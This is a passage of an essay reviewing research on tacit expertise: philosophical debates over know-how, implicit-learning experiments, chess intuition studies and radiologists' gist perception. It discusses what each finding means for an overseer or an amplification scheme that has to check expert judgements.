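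Some arguments against intellectualism concern belief. Ball players catch by moving their eyes ahead of the ball, but believe that they follow it the whole time. If know-how were factual knowledge, it should involve belief, and these players seem to have the wrong one. Intellectualists reply that the players may also have a true belief in a less demanding sense, if believing something just means being disposed to act in ways that would succeed if it were true. Noë gives the example of his dog Pip, who knows how to catch a Frisbee, though it is an open question whether a dog can grasp a proposition. The standard reply is that people also say dogs know facts, such as that their owner is coming home. Noë objects that how people talk does not show what dogs can think.

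Some anti-intellectualists also try to explain knowledge of facts through know-how. Ryle imagined a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out any other distance. Ryle thought such a man no longer really knows the distance. Noë argues that grasping a fact requires grasping the concepts in it, and that to avoid another regress, some concepts must consist in abilities, such as being able to apply "red" to red things. Longworth (2025) compares Ryle with an earlier Oxford philosopher, John Cook Wilson, to examine whether factual knowledge is itself a capacity and, if so, what exercising it consists of. If it is a capacity, then intellectualism, which reduces know-how to factual knowledge, would make know-how a capacity too, and the two views would be closer than they appear.

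### If know-how is knowledge of facts, can people say it?

Experts often can't explain how they do what they do. Some anti-intellectualists argue from this that know-how can't be knowledge of facts, because people can put the facts they know into words. Intellectualists deny that people can always do so. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1968 that explaining a skill is a separate skill, and that small children know how to do many things they can't explain.

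Stanley describes a boxer who is too punch-drunk to explain how he fights a left-handed opponent, but who can act it out and say "This is the way I fight a southpaw." According to Stanley and Krakauer, if sentences with "this" count as putting knowledge into words, the boxer has put his into words. If they don't count, much ordinary factual knowledge can't be put into words either. For example, someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object can know that this object is partly hidden without being able to describe it in any other way. Either way, being unable to describe a skill does not prove that it isn't knowledge of a fact.

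The boxer's sentence, "this is the way", is of little use to anyone who can't see him, because the words don't describe his method. Even a spectator may not learn enough, since he uses only part of his method in any one demonstration. So he still can't articulate what he knows. Even if intellectualists are right about what he knows, that doesn't help an overseer.

The same is true of the later versions, though the reasons differ. On Stanley's account without practical modes, Mary hears and believes the relevant fact, but it does not save her because she is not physically able to swim at that moment. So even when one person can state the fact, another can accept it without gaining the skill.

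Pavese's account fits amplification best, because it compares know-how to a program, and programs are made of parts. If she is right, all know-how breaks down into steps in some sense. But one person carries out all these steps, in the right order and at the right time, and some of them may be movements too basic for that person to have a concept of, let alone a word for. Amplification has to divide the work among separate people, which is possible with long multiplication but not with swimming. An expert's judgement might be like either one, and the comparison with programs gives no way to tell which. It does give researchers some reason to look for the steps from outside, even when the expert can't list them.

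Stanley and Krakauer's account, which divides skill into knowledge and acuity, allows the most of a skill to be put into words. Milner could tell H.M. what to do, and coaches give useful instructions. But Stanley and Krakauer also hold that some improvement comes only with practice. They treat wine tasting and reading medical scans as skills because both involve actively weighing several factors to reach a judgement. An expert might be able to name the factors and still rely on a trained eye or palate to detect them.

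In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) revised their earlier view and described skill as a disposition to know. A good tennis player who faces an unfamiliar shot comes to know what to do, and may easily be able to state that knowledge, for example as "play a drop shot". The disposition produces the right answer each time, but it is not one of the facts the player knows. Someone overseeing such an expert would receive clear, correct verdicts but could check them only by their results.

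Anti-intellectualism doesn't make know-how harder to put into words. Someone who has know-how in Craig's sense can teach it, at least by example, and someone who has it in Habgood-Coote's sense can produce answers about how to do the thing. Ryle thought that experts "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. But he also thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His examples were Izaak Walton on fishing, Mrs Beeton on cooking and Aristotle on reasoning, who all drew their principles from people who already knew how.

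## Can people learn a pattern without being aware of it?

Native speakers learn the usual order of adjectives through what psychologists call implicit learning. People pick up the structure of something without intending to and, it is claimed, without being aware of what they have learned. The claim about awareness matters when trying to draw out an expert's knowledge by asking questions. Questions may help experts who are struggling to put what they know into words, but experts who don't know they are relying on a pattern have no reason to try to describe it.

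Skills like cycling are poor evidence on this question because nobody knows exactly what a cyclist has learned. Experimenters instead invent a pattern, expose people to it, and compare what those people then do with what they say.

### Reber's letter strings

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967, along with the best-known method of studying it, artificial grammar learning. An artificial grammar is a set of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter. To make a string, one follows the arrows from the first state and writes down their letters. The table gives a cut-down version of a grammar that Reber and Rhianon Allen used in 1978.

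| State | Possible next letters | Can the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M (go to 2) or V (go to 3) | No |
| 2 | T (stay at 2) or V (go to 4) | No |
| 3 | X (go to 2) | No |
| 4 | R (go to 3) or T (finish) | Yes |

The string MTTV starts at state 1, moves to 2 with M, stays there for two Ts and ends at 4 with V. The grammar also makes VXV, MVT and MVRXTV.

In a typical experiment, people study about 20 such strings for several minutes, often believing that they are only memorising letters. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed complex rules and asks them to judge which new strings follow the same rules. Under the grammar above, VXTVT follows the rules. VXXV breaks them because no X can follow another X. MVXV also breaks them, but less obviously, because X can follow a V that starts a string, but only R or T can follow the V in MV.

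If half the new strings follow the rules, a guesser will get about 50 out of 100 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, and will get 63 or more right less than 1% of the time. In the letter-string studies described below, groups usually average around 60%, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. Yet participants can describe the rules only sketchily, if at all.

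Reber concluded that people unconsciously learn the grammar, or set of rules, that determines how strings of letters are formed. In a 1969 experiment, participants memorised lists of these strings. They did just as well on the next lists when Reber replaced the letters but kept the grammar, and worse when he changed the grammar.

### Reaction times and the sugar factory

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced another method, the serial reaction time task, in 1987. A symbol appears at one of several places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The participant doesn't know that the positions follow a repeating order. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* describes how responses become gradually faster with practice and much slower when the repeating order stops. The slowing is the important evidence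 that people learned the order, since they would get faster at pressing keys anyway.

In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. In each round, the participant chose how many workers to employ, aiming to keep output at a target such as 9,000 tons. The computer worked out the result from a rule that the participant never saw:

P = 2W − P′ + e

Here P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, P′ is the previous output, and e is randomly −1, 0 or 1. If the previous output was 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers, output rises to 2 × 9 − 6 = 12 thousand tons, ignoring the random term. If the manager then keeps the same workforce, output falls back to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 thousand. Employing 700 or 800 workers at the start would have brought output to within 1,000 tons of the target.

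Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Telling them how best to control it improved their answers but not their control.

### Four ways to test awareness

The simplest test is to ask people what they noticed. This misses anything they forget, think too trivial to mention, or aren't confident enough to say.

The psychologist Zoltan Dienes has used people's confidence instead. After sorting each string, participants say how sure they are. If they do better than chance when they believe they are guessing, they have knowledge that they don't know they have. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011), a survey of the field, describes unconscious knowledge in general in much the same terms.

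Another test is whether people can control how they use their knowledge. The experimenter first asks them to choose strings that fit the pattern, then to choose strings that don't. Someone who consciously knows which strings fit can do both, but someone who is merely drawn to the fitting strings may keep choosing them even when told to avoid them.

Dienes and Ryan Scott also separated knowing that a string is right from knowing why. Participants say whether each answer was a guess, an intuition, a memory or the result of a rule. "Guess" means they don't think they know even that the string is right, while "intuition" means they think they know that it is right but not why. The programmer who was sure that a colleague's code would be hard to maintain would answer "intuition". Someone like this is aware of the judgement but not of its grounds, so an overseer would at least know that there was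 something to ask about.

### Patients with amnesia

Studies of amnesia can test for unconscious learning without relying on what people say about themselves, because amnesia damages the conscious memory that learners would otherwise use. The famous example for movement is the patient H.M.'s mirror drawing. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) had 13 amnesic patients and 14 other people study letter strings. The patients sorted new strings as well as the others did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

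This would prove little if people sort strings by remembering common groups of letters rather than whole strings. So Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire ran further experiments, described in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (1996). Eleven patients and 18 other people saw 23 strings for three seconds each and wrote each one down from memory, going through the set twice. Five minutes later they sorted 32 new strings. Knowlton and Squire had chosen these so that the letter groups in the rule-breaking and rule-following strings were, on average, equally common in the studied set.

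The patients were right about 59% of the time and the others about 61%. The patients accepted 62.5% of the strings that followed the rules and 43.8% of those that broke them, compared with 63.5% and 41.5% for the others. Both groups also preferred strings made of common letter combinations, so they seemed to use information about both the rules and these combinations.

In another experiment, nine of the patients and 12 new volunteers studied strings and then tried to pick out the pairs and triplets of letters that had appeared in them. The volunteers were right 67.4% of the time and the patients 57.7%, which was barely distinguishable from guessing. Knowlton and Squire concluded that conscious memory of the letter groups is not needed for sorting.

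The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it. The groups were small, and a memory too weak for people to do well on a recognition test might still be enough for them to sort strings with 59% accuracy. Simulations of a single memory system that stores the strings poorly also produce normal sorting and impaired recognition.

### Fragments instead of rules

Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau thought that people might know less than Reber supposed and be more aware of it. In their *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), 59 students studied 20 strings, while another 30 studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, which was not enough to learn the whole grammar from. Both groups then judged whether the same new strings followed the grammar. The researchers left out strings that began with a forbidden letter, because the pairs group had no way of recognising them.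 On the rest, students who had studied whole strings were right 59.3% of the time, and those who had studied pairs 61.0%.

In a second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau compared two kinds of rule-breaking string. Some contained a forbidden pair, like the XX in VXXV, and others contained only permitted pairs in the wrong order, like MVXV. Each person's score was the percentage of rule-breaking strings they rejected minus the percentage of rule-following strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. The average was 19.6 for forbidden pairs but only 7.0 for the wrong order. People still did better on the wrong-order strings than people who had studied random strings, and most of this extra knowledge concerned the first two letters.

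To find out whether people were aware of the pairs, Perruchet and Pacteau asked a third set of students to rate how sure they were that each of the 25 possible pairs had appeared. Pairs that had appeared averaged 4.4 on a six-point scale, and the others 3.3. They then used each student's ratings to predict how that student would sort whole strings, assuming that people reject any string containing a pair they don't recognise. The predicted scores averaged 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the students who had sorted the strings in the first experiment. Since these were different people, the similar averages don't prove that individuals sorted strings in this way. But they show that knowledge people can report would have been enough to sort the strings about as well as the students did.

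This is encouraging for amplification. One could judge a whole string by asking people about single pairs, showing each person only one pair, and combining the answers with a simple rule. This would lose no accuracy on ordinary test strings, but it would fail on MVXV, because each of its pairs is acceptable and the mistake is in their order.

Reber replied by citing a 1977 experiment with Selma Lewis, in which people who had studied strings rearranged scrambled letters into new ones. The frequencies of letter pairs in their answers correlated with those in the grammar as a whole (0.72) but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04). Reber took this as evidence of deep knowledge of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau pointed out that the scrambled letters came from strings people had not studied, so the puzzles steered them towards pairs that were rare in the studied strings. Pair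 frequencies in the studied strings also varied very little, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. These objections seriously weaken the result.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they sorted whole strings. But they did not mention this knowledge when asked to describe freely what they knew. So whether they count as aware depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

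### Asking the right question, with enough people

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set two conditions for showing that learning is unconscious. The awareness test must cover the information that people actually used, and it must be sensitive enough to detect any conscious knowledge they have.

Asking people for the rules of a grammar fails the first condition if they learned pairs of letters instead. Asking about the formula in the sugar factory task can fail it in the same way. A manager might succeed by remembering that 800 workers did well the last time output was 6,000 tons. This manager doesn't know the formula and would do badly on questions about it, but could be fully aware of what they remember.

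The sensitivity of an awareness test depends partly on how many people take it. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of a different task, in which people search for a letter T among scattered Ls. Some arrangements recur, and people find the T faster in those. Most of the studies reported that people usually couldn't tell the recurring arrangements from new ones afterwards, and 78.5% of the awareness tests were not statistically significant.

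A non-significant result on an awareness test does not prove that people were unaware. If nobody had been aware of the pattern, about 5% of the tests should have been significant by chance, but 21.5% were. Vadillo and colleagues pooled the results of the studies that gave enough detail and found an average awareness effect of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). When they left out every test that was significant by itself, the average effect was still 0.16.

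The typical study was too small to detect this reliably. With the median of 16 participants, the standard error of the average was 1/√16 = 0.25 standard deviations. A true effect of 0.31 would on average appear as 0.31/0.25 = 1.24 standard errors, while the usual threshold for significance is about 2.1. A study of this size has about a 21% chance of detecting the effect, which is almost exactly the proportion of studies that detected it. It would need 84 participants for an 80% chance.

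Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the participants' learning was conscious. The pooled average doesn't fully support this, because an average above chance doesn't show that every participant was aware, or that awareness produced all the gain in speed. They answer that one should expect a small effect. Someone who clearly remembers two of 12 recurring arrangements and guesses about the rest will recognise seven on average, or 58%, and will wrongly "recognise" 50% of the new ones. Their analysis shows that one can't infer unconscious learning from most of these null results. But it covers only the visual search task, so it doesn't show how often the same mistake occurs in studies of grammar learning.

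To test for unconscious learning, researchers have looked only at participants who score at or below chance on an awareness test. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why learning in this group does not show that the learning was unconscious. Any test score is partly luck, so a group selected for low scores will include people who knew something and were unlucky. Their bad luck does not carry over to the learning measure, on which they will score closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

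Vadillo and colleagues illustrate it with imaginary participants who have only one kind of knowledge, s, and no unconscious knowledge at all. Both measures depend on s, plus separate random errors:

gain in speed (milliseconds) = 100s + 30e₁

awareness score = 0.3s + e₂

Here the knowledge s has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and each error has a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Across 1,000 simulated participants, the average gain in speed was 100 milliseconds. Those who scored zero or less on the awareness test still gained about 70 milliseconds. The same knowledge produced both scores, but the awareness test was much noisier than the measure of speed.

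Shanks's criticism also applies to Dienes's guessing test, which uses only the answers people call guesses. These labels are imprecise, because a person with a faint sense that a string is right may call the answer a guess one time and a slight preference the next.

### Learning that goes beyond fragments

Defenders of implicit learning have two main replies to the idea that people learn only pairs of letters. The first is that people can apply what they learned to new letters. Knowlton and Squire trained people on strings in one set of letters and tested them on the same grammar in another, so that no familiar pair could help. Healthy volunteers were right 56.1% and 60.7% of the time in two rounds of testing, compared with 59.9% and 65.5% when the letters stayed the same. Amnesic patients also did better than chance. So people learn something more abstract than pairs, though not necessarily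 the grammar. They may notice where letters repeat, for example that the second and third letters are the same in both MTTV and HNNP.

The other reply comes from experiments with more complicated grammars. In "the dog who chased the cat that was hiding barked", "dog" and "barked" belong together although other words separate them. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, built invented languages with nested phrases of this kind. They played 168 sentences of nonsense syllables to 80 students in Beijing and asked them only to count the words. A control group of 81 heard random sequences. Each student then heard new sentences in pairs and chose the more familiar one from each.

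When the mistake involved words separated by a nested phrase, the trained students chose the correct sentence 65% of the time and the control group 53%. This advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for how often pairs and triplets of words had occurred and for patterns of repetition. When they said they were purely guessing, the trained students were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the control group. When told to choose the unfamiliar sentence, the trained students still tended to choose the grammatical one. They couldn't say which two of three words belonged to the same grammatical class, scoring 31% where guessing would give 33%.

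This is some of the best evidence for unconscious learning of a complex pattern. The result with unfamiliar sentences matters most, because it doesn't depend on selecting answers afterwards. That result is not conclusive, since the test always came second and some students may have kept answering as they had before. The students also had slightly more control than expected by chance, so they had some conscious knowledge. Rohrmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that people represent nested phrases as such.

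### Mixed recent results

A more direct way to study unconscious learning is to use tasks that don't require people to think about rules, but the results have been disappointing. In *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024) asked people to click on three items in sequence as quickly as possible, where the first item always predicted the third. In their first experiment, which used nonsense words, the 28 adults neither became faster at clicking the predictable word nor reliably slowed down when the researchers broke the rule. Three of them did very well when asked directly about the pattern afterwards, and the same three had shown the expected changes in speed. In a second experiment, 38 people became faster at clicking the predictable item, but again did not reliably slow down when the rule was broken. Earlier experiments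 by Jennifer Misyak and others had found learning in a very similar task.

In *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* (Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues, 2024), people watched sequences of shapes and reproduced them from memory. They recalled sequences that followed a grammar no better than sequences that broke it, but when asked directly which sequences followed the pattern, they did better than chance. Only the more "conscious" test detected learning. Some of the learning may still have been unconscious, because the recall task may have been too insensitive to detect it. Shanks and St. John found the same fault in awareness tests.

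Awareness can also come before learning. Monaghan, Schoetensack and Rebuschat (2019), in *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, had people match sentences in an invented language to moving shapes. The word "tha" came before every name of a shape and "noo" before every name of a movement. People who heard this rule at the start were right 83% of the time during training, and the others 72%. In a second experiment, nobody heard the rule, and learners said after each answer what they had based it on. Those who became aware of the structure did so before their answers improved, although by the end of training they no longer did better than the other learners.

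Researchers on both sides can agree that people learn more than they report unprompted. They disagree about whether any substantial learning happens entirely outside awareness. Better tests may not settle this, because few tests measure only one kind of knowledge. A vague feeling of familiarity can help someone on a recognition test, and conscious memory can help on a test of speed. The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013) points out that the brain's memory systems work in parallel, which makes it hard to define implicit learning in terms of consciousness.

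The gap between what people volunteer and what they recognise matters to an overseer even if no learning is wholly unconscious. Perruchet and Pacteau's students could report most of what they needed when asked about each pair of letters in turn. The researchers could list every pair because five letters make only 25. Nobody has such a list of what an experienced doctor or chess player knows, so an overseer would have to work out which questions to ask before getting the answers.

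## How much of a chess master's skill is intuition?

Psychologists have come closer to drawing up such a list for chess than for any other skill. Chess is also one of the main skills they use to test theories of expert intuition, meaning the fast judgement an experienced person makes without conscious step-by-step reasoning.

Chess suits this research because psychologists can measure both the players and their moves. Players earn Elo ratings from their results. Beginners are below 1000, and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, are mostly above 2500. A player should score about 76% against someone rated 200 points lower. Chess programs, called engines, are now far stronger than any person and can give any position a number, where 1.0 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Researchers can measure how far a move falls short of the engine's best move, so they can tell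 how good a snap judgement was even if the player can't give a reason for it.

### Which moves come to mind

Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, an Amsterdam psychology student who also played chess internationally, showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, compares five grandmasters with five experts, the class just below master, on the same position. These are the averages:

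| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line calculated, counting each side's moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |

Adriaan de Groot had expected the stronger players to calculate deeper, but they didn't. Four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts chose moves that gave up the win. The grandmasters calculated about as much as the experts, but on better moves. The study used only ten players and one position, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in depth.

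De Groot thought that masters see a position differently from the start and so begin their thinking at a more advanced point. If he was right, the difference should appear within seconds. He tested this by showing 14 positions, for 2 to 15 seconds each, to four players, including himself and the former world champion Max Euwe. The players then reported each position from memory. Euwe and de Groot both scored 93%, a city champion 68% and a weaker player 51%.

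The masters remembered what the pieces were doing, sometimes better than where they stood. After seeing one position for five seconds, Euwe correctly placed all 22 pieces. He recalled that the black king was completely shut in, so there had to be a piece on a certain square beside it, and he concluded "that must be a Knight then". In another position the experimenter had left out a black bishop by mistake. De Groot assumed there must be one and went through the squares where it could be. He ruled some out because a bishop there would have attacked one of his pawns, and another because he remembered the queen could move to it.

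### Chunks and templates

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with one master, one good club player and one beginner. Each had five seconds to look at positions with 24 to 26 pieces. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they saw boards with the pieces placed at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

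Chase and Simon proposed that players remember a position as chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up one of about seven places in short-term memory. They looked for the chunks by timing players as they rebuilt a position. Two pieces placed within two seconds of each other often defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same colour and kind. After longer pauses, most of these relations were no more common than would be expected by chance. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, and the beginner's 2.4. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, a castled king with the pieces sheltering it, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

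Chase and Simon worked out this list from the pauses, not from the master's own account, because they thought a player's perception of the board was too fast to describe accurately and "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a grandmaster has stored about 50,000 chunks.

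Chunks can explain intuition if players also learn how to respond to them. In Simon's account, which Gobet and Chassy describe in *Expertise and Intuition*, a player learns through practice to link each pattern to a possible action, so that a certain arrangement of pawns near the king brings a bishop sacrifice to mind. The player may have worked the idea out slowly the first time, but later remembers it on seeing the pattern. The move often works in similar positions but may not be the best one in this position. Gary Klein's model of how firefighters make decisions relies on recognition in much the same way.

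The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3, but if everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, a master should recall larger chunks, not more of them. Fernand Gobet and Simon later proposed that chunks a player sees very often grow into templates, larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. A player can fill in these details in about a quarter of a second. Gobet and Chassy simulated this process with a computer program called CHREST, which recognises one pattern after another and builds a picture of the whole position by the end of the viewing time.

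### One whole or many parts?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, rejected Simon's account. They thought that learners begin with separate features and rules and leave them behind as they improve. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates the stages with chess:

1. A novice learns a fixed value for each piece and the rule to exchange pieces whenever the ones captured are worth more than the ones lost.
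2. An advanced beginner learns from examples to recognise a weakened king's side, which has no exact definition, and follows maxims such as attacking it.
3. A competent player chooses a plan, such as an attack on the king, and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it.
4. A proficient player, who is rated a master, sees at once that an attack is called for but has to calculate how to carry it out.
5. An expert, here a grandmaster, sees both the goal and the move.

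According to Dreyfus, an expert in a familiar situation doesn't solve problems or "even think". If an overseer asked such an expert for reasons, the expert could give only rules that they no longer use to reach the judgement.

Dreyfus's evidence from chess is an informal experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still did better than a slightly weaker master over a series of games. Gobet and Chassy object that the Dreyfus brothers don't say how far apart the players were in strength, or whether Kaplan played as well as usual. In a controlled experiment with more players, a second task that occupied their attention made their moves substantially worse. The brothers did accept that a master sometimes calculates to reach a position that he then judges by intuition.

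The theories also differ over how the expert perceives the board. If a grandmaster grasps it as what the Dreyfus brothers called "an unanalyzable whole", a crowded position should be no harder to judge at a glance than one with few pieces. If players instead build up the whole from chunks, a crowded board should take longer to perceive, and their judgement after a few seconds should be less accurate.

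Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested the intuition of 63 players, from candidate masters rated just over 2000 to 17 world-class players rated 2600 or more. The players looked at 56 positions for five seconds each and rated them on a seven-point scale, from −3 for a decisive advantage to Black to +3 for a decisive advantage to White. Candidate masters' ratings differed from an engine's verdict by 1.58 points on average, and world-class players' ratings by 1.17.

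For comparison, someone who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by an average of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/7 = 1.71 points, because the seven verdicts came up equally often. In five seconds, candidate masters, who would beat most club players, did only slightly better than that. The best players in the world reached a useful but rough verdict.

The players' ratings explained 44% of the variation in their errors. This figure measures how closely the accuracy of quick judgements follows rating among these players, not how much of chess skill is intuition. Stronger players could judge more accurately even if their ratings depended mainly on another ability that good judges also tend to have, such as accurate calculation.

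Players were off by 1.50 points on boards with about 25 pieces and by 1.31 on boards with about 16. This favours Gobet's theory over that of the Dreyfus brothers, who would predict no difference. The result isn't decisive, because a crowded position also has more ways to develop and may be harder to judge by any method, including one that processes the whole board at once, as chess-playing neural networks do.

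The players might also have run very quickly through the criteria in chess manuals, such as king safety, the material on each side and pawn structure. Chassy and colleagues reply that just counting up to 24 pieces at the speed of speech would take more than five seconds, and that manuals seldom explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. The counting argument is weak, because Euwe could report the balance of material after a five-second look. The argument about weighing is better, but the researchers didn't ask the players for their reasons, so the study doesn't show how much of their fast judgement they could have explained.

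### Fast games and slow games

If recognition accounts for most of a master's skill, masters should lose little when they have to hurry. In 2004 Bruce Burns reported that players' rankings in blitz tournaments, where each had five minutes for the whole game, explained between 64% and 81% of the variation in their rankings in slower chess. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) point out in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that this leaves 19% to 36% unexplained. Rankings are also a poor measure of how much hurrying hurts play, because everyone could play much worse in blitz and still finish in the same order. Blitz still involves some deliberation, since stronger players sometimes spend more than a minute and a half of their five minutes on a single move.

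Gobet and Simon found that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played only slightly worse against several masters at once, with less time per move, than against one opponent. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646. Critics replied that such a drop would have taken him from first to about 60th in the world. Both descriptions are fair. A player rated 2750 would be expected to score about 65% against one rated 2646, but a player rated 2646 is still good enough to be a grandmaster.

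Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose. Both stronger and weaker players improved on their first idea, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% in difficult ones. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose anything, so the first move wasn't purely intuitive. If so, the comparison probably understates how much thinking time helps.

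Vidulich and Tsang compared the moves of 20 grandmasters who had played in both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. The players averaged three minutes per move at standard speed and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The researchers counted any move that a chess engine could improve on, however slightly, as a blunder. Grandmasters blundered on 20% of moves at standard speed and 27% in blitz, and the average blunder grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. The average loss therefore rose from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns per move, an increase of about one pawn every five or six moves.

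Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition cannot be the main basis of expertise. Players did worse when hurried, but the engine still could not improve on 73% of their blitz moves, compared with 80% when they had 24 times as long. Some of the 73% were probably obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece, that a weaker player would also have found. The study included no weaker players, so it can't show how much of this success was due to expertise.

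The second part of the study covered 11 world championship matches between seven players, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. They spent an average of over six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two between moves 36 and 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then fell sharply once they had more time.

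Before the champions ran short of time, their moves that took less than a minute were more accurate than their slower ones, probably because they moved quickly when the right move was clear and spent more time on difficult positions. Between moves 36 and 40, when they had to hurry whether or not the move was clear, their fast moves became much worse. The champions were evidently good at telling when they could trust a first impression. But as Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge, players also think while their opponent is deciding, so some of the fast moves may have come from calculation.

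### What a master can put into words

Masters can report the lines they calculate. If a player says "I take the knight, the bishop takes back, and then my queen attacks two pieces", another player or an engine can check every move. Masters can say much less about why they considered only a few of the 30 or 40 legal moves in a typical position.

De Groot described how this ability to explain gradually weakens. A player may know that a certain move is correct in an opening they have memorised, or that a method works in a type of position they can roughly describe. They may know the method but not which features of the position made them think of it. They may have only a feeling, like the expert who said that he sometimes feels like playing such a move in such a position. In the extreme case, the player isn't even aware that past experience prompted the idea.

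Some evidence suggests that chess players can recognize patterns without being aware of it. In an experiment that Küchelmann and colleagues describe, researchers flashed a simple position too briefly for people to see it consciously, then asked whether the king was in check in a second position. Experts answered faster when the right answer was the same for both positions, but novices did not.

Masters also differ in how much they can explain. Euwe organised his thinking into explicit plans and had the least trouble thinking aloud, whereas the grandmaster Salo Flohr found it difficult. De Groot believed that one master may be able to state a method that another uses only by feel, and that this makes little difference to their play. He also thought that intuitive experience becomes knowledge a player can state once the player is fully aware of it. Another master may therefore be able to explain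 what one can't put into words. But De Groot added that no player can describe in any detail how they classify positions.

A player who can't say where a move came from may still be able to justify it. Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans argue that intuitive chess moves are rational because players can justify them. Gobet, in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, thinks that both they and Hubert Dreyfus go too far. A player can often defend a move by calculating the replies to it, even if calculation played no part in bringing the move to mind. That is enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether the move is good. But unless a line ends in checkmate or some other clear result, the player still has to judge its final position, and usually does so by intuition.

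Researchers can still write down a store of patterns like a master's, because a program that learns chunks keeps each one in a form a person could read. These patterns are not a copy of what is in any master's head, and it is easier to simulate how players remember positions than how a grandmaster chooses a move. Reading 50,000 patterns at one a minute would also take one person about 21 forty-hour weeks. A tree of people could share the work, each checking whether a few hundred patterns appear on the board, and none of them would need a master's skill. They would then have many suggested moves and no obvious way to choose between them, which is the objection the Dreyfus brothers raised to Simon's theory. They could calculate what follows from each move, but they would still need someone to judge the resulting positions.

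## What do clinicians notice before they can give a reason?

Clinicians also judge whole situations quickly. Chess players can check their judgments with an engine right away, but clinicians have to wait for a biopsy or blood culture result, or for the patient to get better or worse. Researchers have used such outcomes to test a radiologist's first glance at a breast scan, a family doctor's feeling that a child is sicker than the examination suggests, and a nurse's sense that a premature baby is becoming infected.

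### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often report an impression of an image before they have examined it. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Kundel and Nodine found that experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities in X-rays shown for a fifth of a second. That could be luck if their eyes happened to land near the abnormalities.

*Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and others showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) for between a quarter of a second and two seconds each. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image was with better than chance accuracy, but they did no better than chance when they then marked the abnormality's position on an outline of the breast. Evans and colleagues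 concluded that the radiologists were responding to something spread across the whole image, which they called its gist.

If so, the gist might be present before a tumour is visible. Brennan, Evans, Wolfe and colleagues showed 23 specialists 200 mammograms of single breasts, each for half a second. A blank shape then covered the breast, and the specialist rated the image from 0 (confident it was normal) to 100 (confident it was abnormal). The images came in five sets of 40. One set was from women who still had no cancer two years later, and the researchers compared each of the other four sets with it.

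| Images | Median score (0.5 = guessing) |
|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 |
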